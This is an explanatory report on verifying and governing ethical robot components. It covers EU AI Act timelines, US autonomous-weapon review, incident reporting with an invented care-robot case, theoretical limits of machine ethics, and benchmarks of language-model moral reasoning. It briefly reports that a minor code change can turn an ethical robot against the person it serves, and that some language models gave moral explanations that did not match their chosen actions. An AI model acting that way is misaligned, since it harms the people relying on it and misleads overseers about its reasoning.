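The Digital Omnibus delays the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, in sections 1 to 3 of its third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect.

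Once the duties start, a provider will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the system is suitably accurate. It must then complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements. Providers can do this themselves for most stand-alone systems, but many biometric systems and regulated products need an outside assessor. Public bodies and some private companies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems.

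A system is classed as high-risk mainly because of what people use it for, not because it contains moral rules. Some rule-based programs may not count as AI under the Act, whose introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A robot that combines such rules with learned vision is much more likely to be covered. The omnibus also amended the EU's machinery regulation, so the maker of a care robot needs to check both laws.

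### The US review of autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main rule for autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised directive requires senior officials to approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals.

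The reviewers look for evidence that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators also need adequate training and easily understood controls (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

The exemptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. Weapons that engage only targets that a human operator has selected are generally exempt too. A drone with Arkin's ethical governor would therefore probably need the review if it chose its own targets, but not if an operator chose each one and the governor could only veto the strike. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

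This board is strong on paper because its members can refuse approval twice. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever stopped or changed a weapon. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Some secrecy is unavoidable, but the department could, without describing any weapon, publish how many it had reviewed, rejected and sent back for changes.

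CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is not clear whether the department has issued the new version, so a team preparing for review in December 2026 should confirm which text applies.

A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would protect troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced human judgment. Senators Coons and Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put requirements for review and verification into law so that the department could not remove them by rewriting its own directive. By July, a Senate panel had approved rules on autonomous weapons, according to *U.S. Senate Panel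 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* in Arms Control Today. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include safeguards in the 2027 defense bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

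## Reporting errors and checking again after changes

A review board approves one version of a component based on evidence that is never complete. People who live with the robot will notice errors that the tests missed, and every repair creates a version the board has not reviewed.

Trials before release should produce the first error reports, but they will miss some rare faults. Suppose a fault affects one fall in 20, and a three-month trial in people's homes includes ten falls. The chance that the fault appears at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Checks on the next version therefore have to use reports from people using the released one.

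### What a report should contain

This invented report concerns ALMI, the home-care robot, running the repaired rule R3′:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Situation | Bedroom, 3:12 a.m., user alone. The user fell, refused help and stopped responding half a minute later |
| Version | Rule set 14, speech software 3.2 |
| Input facts | HumanOnFloor; humanAssents false; userResponsive true |
| Rules that fired | R3′, whose "unless" clause banned a call for one minute |
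| Action taken | No call |
| Action expected | A call within four minutes |
| Harm | Over four hours on the floor with a broken hip |
| Who disagrees | Nobody. The user, the daughter and the nurse all think the robot should have called |

The daughter who found the user can describe the situation, the harm and what she expected, but she cannot know which rule fired. A good form has fields only for what she knows, and the software attaches the rest. The form should also accept reports of faults that caused no harm. If the daughter had visited five minutes after the fall, the user might have been fine, but the fault would have been the same.

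### The ethical black box

The technical fields have to come from a recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for such a recorder, which is modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. The ethical black box stores sensor readings, commands to the motors and the robot's decisions, each with the date and time. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording does not affect what the robot does.

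Most of the fields for a robot's data are optional in the draft standard, including the robot's version number and the code and reason for each decision. A recorder could therefore meet the standard and still leave an investigator unable to tell which rules the robot had or which one it applied. A team with a rule-based component should make these fields compulsory.

When the recorder is full, it overwrites its oldest records. An example in the draft holds 400 records, which would cover less than seven minutes at one per second. Flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and some car recorders only 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). A relative may not complain until days after a fall, so the software should save a separate copy of the minutes around every emergency.

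Bremner and colleagues built a recorder into their robot that follows Asimov's laws. About once a second, it logged:

- the robot's beliefs
- the rule it executed and the results of any comparisons between tasks
- the tasks it considered and their scores on each measure
- the positions of the robots and objects.

In one trial, a second robot stood in for a human and walked towards danger. The log showed five options for the first robot, three of which would have let the "human" get too close to the danger. Of the other two, the robot chose the one that kept it further from the danger. It did not consider how far either would take it from an ordered destination, because it had no belief that anyone had given an order. If someone had given one, an investigator reading this log would know to check how the robot receives orders before looking for a fault in the rules.

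Bremner and colleagues note that car companies have let only their own experts see this kind of data and argue that outsiders need access too. The draft standard also allows a home robot's data to include sound clips and camera images, so users should have a say in who sees them.

### Tracing a report to its cause

An investigator can work through three steps:

1. Compare the input facts with what really happened. If a fact was wrong, correct it and replay the case. If the component still does the wrong thing, there is a second fault to find.
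2. Work out by hand what the rules require, given the recorded facts. If the component did something else, the program is wrong.
3. Give the people affected the same account of the case and ask what the robot should have done. If they agree on a different action, a rule is wrong or missing. If they disagree with each other, the problem is a moral disagreement.

| Cause | Example | What it calls for |
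|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The software hears a groan as "no" | Better sensing or a second question, and a new estimate of the error rate |
| Wrong program | The robot finishes fetching ingredients before it calls | A correction to the code, and an explanation of why the earlier checks missed the fault |
| Wrong rule | No rule covers a user who refuses help and then loses consciousness | A new draft, agreed with users and carers, and a new search for conflicts |
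| Moral disagreement | The user wants a refusal to be final, and the daughter wants a call every time | A decision by the review board, or a setting that the user chooses in advance |

A worried daughter is much more likely to send a report than a user with dementia is. If a team settles each moral disagreement separately by changing the rule to suit whoever complained, it could gradually move the rules towards what relatives want, without anyone having decided to do so.

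### Turning one report into a permanent test

In the example, the input facts were right when the robot recorded them and the program followed R3′, so the fault is in the rules. The robot needs to keep checking on someone who has refused help. One possible repair adds two rules:

```
R4  when UserReplies then AskAgain within 1 minute
      unless (not userOnFloor)
R5  when NoReply then Call within 2 minutes
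```

The team then writes the incident as a test, with times in minutes and seconds:

```
0:00  HumanOnFloor
0:10  the user refuses help
0:40  the user stops responding
PASS  if the robot calls by 3:30
```

The deadline follows from the new rules. The robot must ask again by 1:10. If it waits 20 seconds for an answer, NoReply occurs by 1:30, and the call is due within two minutes after that.

The team should first run this test on the old version to confirm that it fails. It should also add similar cases, such as a user who stops responding at 0:20 or 2:30, and one who keeps refusing, whom the robot should leave alone. If the cause had been a misheard groan, the test would need the original recording, because a test that started from correct input facts would skip the faulty step.

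The team now runs this as a regression test on every later version to check that the fault has not come back.

The repair also introduces a conflict between R5 and R3′. Suppose a user fails to reply at minute 0, comes round, tries to stand, then falls again at minute 1.5 and refuses help. If the robot has not yet called, R5 requires a call by minute 2, but R3′ bans one until minute 2.5. ALMI's smoke-alarm rule had the same problem. The team must therefore check the whole rule set for conflicts again, and ask users and clinicians whether someone who has just come round should be able to cancel the call.

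### Choosing what to check again

Tests that replay stored input facts are usually quick, so a team can run all of them after every change. Proofs and trials with people can take much longer, so the team should list the rules, code, thresholds and assumptions that each one depends on, and repeat it when any of these change.

The two-task proofs for Bremner and colleagues' robot are quick enough to repeat after every edit, but the three-task proofs of the three laws would take about nine days in total on one computer. The table shows how a team might decide when to repeat the proofs.

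| Change | Proofs to repeat | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping two of the laws | All | All |
| Lowering the danger threshold from 1.5 metres to 1 | None, because the model contained only the results of comparisons | Cases on either side of the new threshold |
| Treating distances within half a metre as equal | The argument that preferences cannot form a cycle, and every proof that relies on it | Cases with three or more similar tasks |
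| A new sensor or speech model | None, unless it changes the possible facts or the assumptions about them | Error rates, delays and stored recordings |
| A new user preference | None, if the proofs covered every permitted setting | Cases that the setting affects |

Even when every proof remains valid, a new threshold needs the approval of the people who agreed to the old one. User preferences are easier to check in advance. Charisi and colleagues point out that when designers leave a setting open for the customer, they can verify that it does not violate more general principles. For example, a team could let users choose how often ALMI asks again after a refusal, and check every permitted interval.

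Changes can also interact. Bremner and colleagues later switched on an extra rule that favoured arriving early at the meeting point, and at the same time lowered the danger thresholds to 1 metre to suit their small arena. The robot then stopped the "human" much closer to the danger. The extra rule had the lowest priority and probably took effect only because the lower threshold made two options tie on the robot's own safety. Tests of a new threshold should therefore also cover the lower-priority rules.

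Small edits need as much control as large ones. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) found that a minor change to an ethical robot's program could make it act against the person it was meant to help. At a minimum, a second person should approve each change to the ethical encoding, and the robot should be unable to load an unapproved version.

### Near misses in aviation and public AI incidents

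In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before it publishes anything. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days.

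Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news coverage, so they contain cases like Stanford's formula for allocating vaccines, which became a public controversy.

| | Confidential aviation reports | Public AI incident databases |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources | People who were there, often describing their own mistakes | Journalists, researchers and members of the public |
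| What they collect | Near misses, confusing procedures and other hazards | Mostly harm or controversy that became public |
| What goes unreported | Errors nobody noticed or wanted to admit | Most near misses, and errors in private homes or inside companies |

Neither kind of collection can give an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. A rise in reports could mean more errors or more willingness to report them.

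The clearest evidence that reporting helps comes from individual hazards, such as a misleading chart that somebody corrects after a pilot reports it. Showing that reporting has reduced accidents overall is much harder, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Makers of care robots could still copy aviation's confidential reporting, because a carer who turned off ALMI's microphone by mistake is more likely to admit it to an outside body than to an employer. A team can also measure whether its reports are useful by counting how often a fault returns after a repair.

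### Reporting duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives these limits, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest time to report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement of EU law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

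The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A team should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version and speak to the authorities before installing a repair.

It is hard to say whether this duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, did not postpone Article 73, which formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. However, the Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that. Together, these provisions probably leave Article 73 with little to cover until the postponed rules start. The exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid repairing older systems, since a significant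 change would make the full set of duties apply. It is unclear whether adding two rules would count as a significant change.

Care robots that count as machinery will instead be covered by similar reporting duties that the European Commission must add to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Reports on systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model will go to the EU's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The reporting duties for the largest general-purpose models themselves were never postponed (National Law Review).

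A wrong moral choice counts as a serious incident only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. The case of the user who spent four hours on the floor with a broken hip would probably qualify. If ALMI called an ambulance against a competent user's wishes, that could be a clear ethical error, but it would probably not qualify unless the call also breached a legal duty. Filming a user undressing might qualify as a breach of privacy law. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the Commission has drafted guidance on what counts as a serious incident, though it is not clear whether the final version has appeared.

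The US state laws are much narrower. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

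New York's law would not require ALMI's makers to report the broken hip, because they do not train a model of that size and the robot was following its rules. Even the reports it does require are exempt from the state's public records law, so other developers may never learn about a fault their own systems share, as happened to TWA in 1974.

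## Why open-ended ethical judgement resists verification

A team can turn the case of the broken hip into a regression test because the user, the daughter and the nurse all agree that the robot should have called. Some moral questions can't be turned into tests this way, because people may disagree about the answer, the rules may use words with unsettled meanings, or an unforeseen fact may change what is right. Theorists have also proved that no computer can reliably answer certain ethical questions, although these proofs matter much less for a small component than they first appear to.

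### When nobody can supply the right answer

Dennis and Fisher use the trolley problems, which grew out of Philippa Foot's work, to show that an ethical question can lack an agreed answer. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push someone into its path. Small changes to the story change what people think is right, and there is no general agreement on many of the answers. A tester who runs such a case has no test oracle (a known correct answer to compare with the program's output), and asking ethicists only shows which of their views the output matches.

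People who disagree about the best action often agree about the worst ones, so a partial test is still possible. Suppose a robot's user has fallen and refuses help. Some people would call for help at once and others would wait and ask again, but nobody would defend locking the front door. A tester can pass any action that an affected person seriously defends, and fail all others. A robot that called on Monday and waited on Tuesday in identical circumstances would also pass, so the team needs a separate test for consistency.

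Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) point out in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that designers can also stipulate a set of norms and call behaviour moral when it complies and immoral when it does not. This criterion is clear, but Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that it reflects how morality itself works. A proof that ALMI obeys R3′ uses such a stipulated standard.

### Adding facts to a rule that looks complete

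R3′ requires ALMI to call emergency support within four minutes if a user is on the floor and does not respond. Hardly anyone would object to this rule. The table adds facts to the case one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

| Fact added | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| None | Call an ambulance |
| The user is dying of cancer and has signed a statement refusing to go to hospital | Probably call the hospice nurse instead |
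| The nurse cannot arrive for three hours | Doubtful |
| An ambulance crew could relieve the user's pain at home | Probably call an ambulance |
| The last crew took the user to hospital anyway, and the daughter promised it would never happen again | Doubtful |

The robot's input facts are the same in all five rows, so R3′ requires the same call each time. The developers could add a measure and an "unless" clause for each new fact, and each clause would be reasonable, but they could not know when to stop. A check for insufficiency covers only the harms someone has listed. Calinescu and colleagues say that formal criteria for when a set of rules is sufficient still need to be developed.

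Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that no set of rules could describe what a person should do in every conceivable situation. His example was a traffic light that shows red and green together because of a fault. Stopping is probably safest, but it may cause some further difficulty later. Turing offered this as an observation and did not prove it. His claim covers every situation in the world, while a component receives only the situations that its inputs can describe. An engineer can prove that R3′ gives an answer for every combination of its inputs, but not that those inputs include everything that matters.

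### Words with unsettled edges

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave one explanation of why rules leave some cases unsettled. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called this feature of language open texture. He thought better drafting could not remove it, because lawmakers cannot foresee every case and have not decided what they want in those they did not foresee.

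ALMI's rules have the same open texture. A hospice nurse may or may not count as "emergency support", and a user who groans may or may not count as "responsive". Engineers can settle such questions for the program by definition, for example by treating any sound as a response, which makes the program precise enough to verify. During validation, somebody still has to judge whether the definition fits what people meant by the word.

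*On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) notes that moral words such as "generous" and "selfish" both describe behaviour and judge it, and that philosophers disagree about whether the two are separable. If they are not, a definition based only on sensor readings will sometimes differ from the word's meaning.

Hart also thought that most cases are clear, and that rules would be useless if they weren't. Open texture is therefore a good reason to expect some failures at the edges of a rule, but not to give up on verifying the clear cases.

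### Particularism

The moral particularist Jonathan Dancy goes further, denying that right action depends on any finite set of principles. In one of his examples, you borrow a book from a friend, which is normally a reason to return it to them. You then discover that the friend stole it from a library, so having borrowed it from them is no longer a reason to return it to them. Dancy argues that any reason can count in favour of an action in one case and not in another.

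A rule can include the exception by requiring people to return what they borrow unless the lender stole it. SLEEC rules do this with defeaters. Particularists would answer that the exceptions have no end. Philosophers have not settled this, and the example does not establish it, because a list of exceptions could be long and still finite.

If Dancy is right, tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because one extra detail could reverse the correct answer to a case the component has passed. How much this matters depends on what the system does. A rule that is wrong once in a thousand cases does little damage in a robot that reminds people about lunch, but a lot in one that decides whether to override a refusal of treatment.

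### A question no computer can always answer

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a trolley case with a clear right answer that a computer cannot always find. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch, along with its source code. A robot holding the engineer must release the engineer if the software would never send a trolley towards workers on the track, and must otherwise keep holding the engineer.

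The proof uses the halting problem. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take any program B and any input y for it.
2. Write switch software A that receives a string of n digits and runs B on y for n steps.
3. If B stops within those n steps, A sends the trolley towards the workers. Otherwise, A finishes without doing so.
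4. A always finishes quickly, but some input makes it endanger the workers exactly when B would eventually stop.

A robot that could always judge the switch software correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument applies to a person who uses a program to check a robot.

The theorem assumes that the robot must judge any program, on inputs of unlimited length, and always answer correctly. A team checking a bounded component does not face those conditions. If the switch accepts at most 1,000 digits, for instance, the robot can run B for 1,000 steps and see whether it stops. A component with 20 yes-or-no inputs and ten bits of memory has 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations of input and memory, and a computer can check them all.

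The team can also refuse software that is too hard to judge. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a proof that a computer can check. In their story, the robot would then hold the engineer until the engineer proved the software safe. The drawback is that some harmless software never gets approved because nobody can find a proof.

Englert and colleagues accept that the impossible cases might be rare and artificial. They also warn that a government could cite the theorem to excuse a weapon's misconduct as unavoidable. That excuse would be false for a component small enough to check completely.

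### How hard it is to judge a plan

A computer could answer some questions in principle but not in a reasonable time. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) studies how hard it is to check a plan under six ethical principles. It applies each principle to diverting a trolley and to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Divert? | Push? | Difficulty of checking |
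|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in it is bad in itself | Yes | No | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | Skipping some of its actions would not have avoided any harm that remains at the end | No | No | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | No harm is a means to its goal | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | It meets five conditions, including the two on bad actions and instrumental harm | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
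| Utilitarianism | No reachable outcome is better | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan would have avoided any harm that remains at the end | No | No | PSPACE-complete |

Under deontology, the checker looks up the value of each action once, so a plan with 30 actions needs 30 look-ups. Under "do no harm", the checker may have to try leaving out every possible combination of actions. Ten actions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations and 30 have about 1.07 billion. A computer that tried a million combinations per second would need about 18 minutes for 30 actions and about 36,500 years for 60.

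Cleverer methods are often much faster than this. But no method can solve every large case of a co-NP-complete problem quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard and probably harder. Checking a plan against utilitarianism or Asimov's law is PSPACE-complete because it requires comparing the plan with everything else the agent could have done.

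Lindner and colleagues assume a finite list of facts, actions with known effects, and an agreed number for the moral value of each fact and action, so their results do not address moral disagreement or faulty sensors. The results describe how computation grows in the worst case, which does not rule out checking a component that makes ten-step plans. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) notes that this approach reduces permissibility to model checking, for which engineers already have tools. The approach requires a firm limit on the length of plans.

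Even an easy check can miss harm, because these principles count only harm that remains at the end. A robot could break someone's arm and then get it treated, and the break would not count. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact that becomes true when harm occurs and stays true, but the modeller has to think of adding it.

Stenseke surveyed results like these across consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics and concluded that "perfect moral machines are impossible". "Perfect" is an important qualification. The conclusion concerns machines that would have to find the best answer to very general problems, and Stenseke recommends aiming for the best possible answer with limited time and information. It also assumes that P does not equal NP. (The paper adds the condition that the extended Church–Turing thesis is false. That thesis holds roughly that no physical device is vastly faster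 than an ordinary computer, so the argument seems to need it to be true.)

Stenseke acknowledges that the results may have little relevance to many real systems. A self-driving car, for example, splits its work into smaller tasks instead of solving one enormous moral problem.

A more doubtful argument in the paper uses Rice's theorem, which extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. By analogy, Stenseke suggests that a moral language cannot be decidable while people disagree about its terms. But Rice's theorem concerns precisely defined properties of arbitrary programs. Disagreement about what "harm" means is not a computational problem, and even unlimited computing power would not resolve it.

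### Ways round the obstacles, and what they cost

The simplest response is to give the component a narrower job. ALMI could handle falls only for users who have no special instructions about emergency care, which removes most of the cases in the table about the dying user. This also excludes people who might need the robot most. Somebody has to keep the list of eligible users up to date, because a user can sign such instructions after the robot arrives. If the people affected cannot agree even on a narrow job, Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the project.

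Engineers can also prove that certain acts never occur. "The robot never gives an injection" is easy to state as □¬inject, and the proof does not depend on anyone's theory of ethics. This works only for acts engineers can describe physically, so "The robot never harms anyone" still raises the problem of defining "harm". A robot that does nothing also satisfies every such ban.

Another option is for the component to represent moral uncertainty by considering several ethical views at once. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), a program decides whether to make a recommendation that would help a student pass an exam but would use students' data without consent. When the exam was the only consideration, the program chose to make the recommendation. When the researchers added a ban on violating data protection, every argument for making it faced an objection.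 They describe the conflict as a moral dilemma in which neither choice is inferior.

A program can also weigh the views by how likely each is to be correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team gives 60% to the view that a refusal of help is final and 40% to the view that safety comes first. On the first view, calling is worth −10 and not calling 0. On the second, calling is worth 0 and not calling −30. The totals are:

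```
calling:      0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 0     = −6
not calling:  0.6 × 0     + 0.4 × (−30) = −12
```

The robot should call, although the view against calling is more likely to be right. But if the team had scored an unwanted call at −25, calling would total −15 and the robot should not call. Neither view specifies how its scores compare with the other's, so the team has to choose how to put them on a common scale. A model checker can confirm the arithmetic, but it can't confirm that the team chose the right scale.

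Handing unclear cases to a person avoids that choice, but the component has to recognise them. For the dying user, R3′ receives the same facts as in an ordinary fall, so the component can't flag the case as unclear and pass it to a person. A team could hand over more cases, but this would require more staff and delay more decisions. If a fleet made 50,000 decisions a year and passed on 2% of them, people would have 1,000 to make, some of them at night. Those people may also disagree, so the answer a user gets could depend on who is on duty.

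Finally, values change. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values could recheck itself against standard scenarios and raise a warning if the new values conflict with them. This works if the system stores what it learns as explicit rules. The scenarios also need reviewing, since a warning may mean that the user has unusual values or that the scenarios are out of date. Calinescu and colleagues consider how to let a robot adapt to new norms while it is running, without losing the guarantees that engineers proved beforehand, an open research problem.

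### Testing moral reasoning in language models

Language models can discuss cases that no written rule covers, so a team might prefer a model that reasons well to an ever-longer set of rules, but it would then have to test the model's reasoning. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). Knoks and Slavkovik illustrate the difference with two people who donate to Doctors Without Borders, one because people are dying and the other because most doctors have brown eyes. The charity receives the same money from each, but only the first donates for a morally appropriate reason.

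The difference matters for new cases, because the second donor would stop giving if the doctors' eyes were blue, but it is hard to measure. Haas and colleagues call a model's imitation of moral reasoning without understanding the "facsimile problem". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models do not have it. A release decision does not need to settle whether a model is competent in this sense, because what matters to the user is how the system will behave.

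Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models' answers match human judgements, and so may not properly assess the moral reasoning that models need in real use.

Test cases can also be simpler than real situations. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that models generally did better than non-expert people on standard ethical vignettes. It warns that such tests may greatly overestimate the models' skill, because the vignette's writer has already separated the morally relevant facts from the irrelevant ones. A robot in a real home has to separate them itself.

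MoReBench tries to score reasoning directly. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, each with a list of points that philosophers think a good analysis should include, and a language model judges whether an answer includes each point. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the low scores on this test are misleading, because a good answer need not mention every relevant point. They asked models to write the lists themselves. The table shows how much of the philosophers' lists five of the models covered on 100 dilemmas.

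| Model | In an ordinary answer | In a list of points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

This is good evidence that the models can identify relevant considerations, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and old model, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at listing considerations but much worse at writing an analysis. The models' lists also contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers' lists, and a list with more points will match more of them whether or not its author can weigh them. Zhu and Lazar agree that listing considerations and organising them into a sound answer are different tasks.

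They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, so an unchanged model could have gone from failing an 80% pass mark to passing it.

A model's sophisticated moral language may not reflect how it will act. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the explanations of 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Models of every size overwhelmingly used the language of the top two stages, which appeal to general principles and which few adults reach. Some models gave explanations that did not match the actions they chose. The paper concludes that stage scores do not reliably indicate readiness for deployment, and proposes testing models on dilemmas in which the noblest-sounding answer is wrong.

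Other researchers want to do without a human standard. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring structural conditions for competence before anyone decides which values a model should have. This avoids the need for an oracle, but a model could have coherent values that most people would find appalling. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* also points out that benchmarks with different definitions of competence lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

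### Could such tests support a release?

Haas and colleagues, quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, call proof of moral competence "key evidence for the safe deployment of AI systems". This is plausible, because a system that acts for good reasons should cope better with cases nobody tested. But it is unclear whether a higher score on any current test predicts fewer serious mistakes in use.

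Tests of open-ended ethical judgement are more useful for stopping a release than for approving one. Zhu and Lazar cite a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. If a model for a care robot behaved like that, there would be good grounds to reject it, whatever its average score. A model that passed the same test might still fail when given a different kind of irrelevant detail.

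A high score could reasonably support a limited use, such as suggesting considerations to a hospital ethics committee that makes the decision itself. The evidence is best for the model's ability to list relevant considerations, and the committee can ignore a bad suggestion. Stenseke doubts that any general benchmark could work for every machine, because competent behaviour in a classroom differs so much from competent behaviour in fast traffic. The hospital would therefore need to test the model on cases like its own, with identifying details removed but irrelevant details left in.
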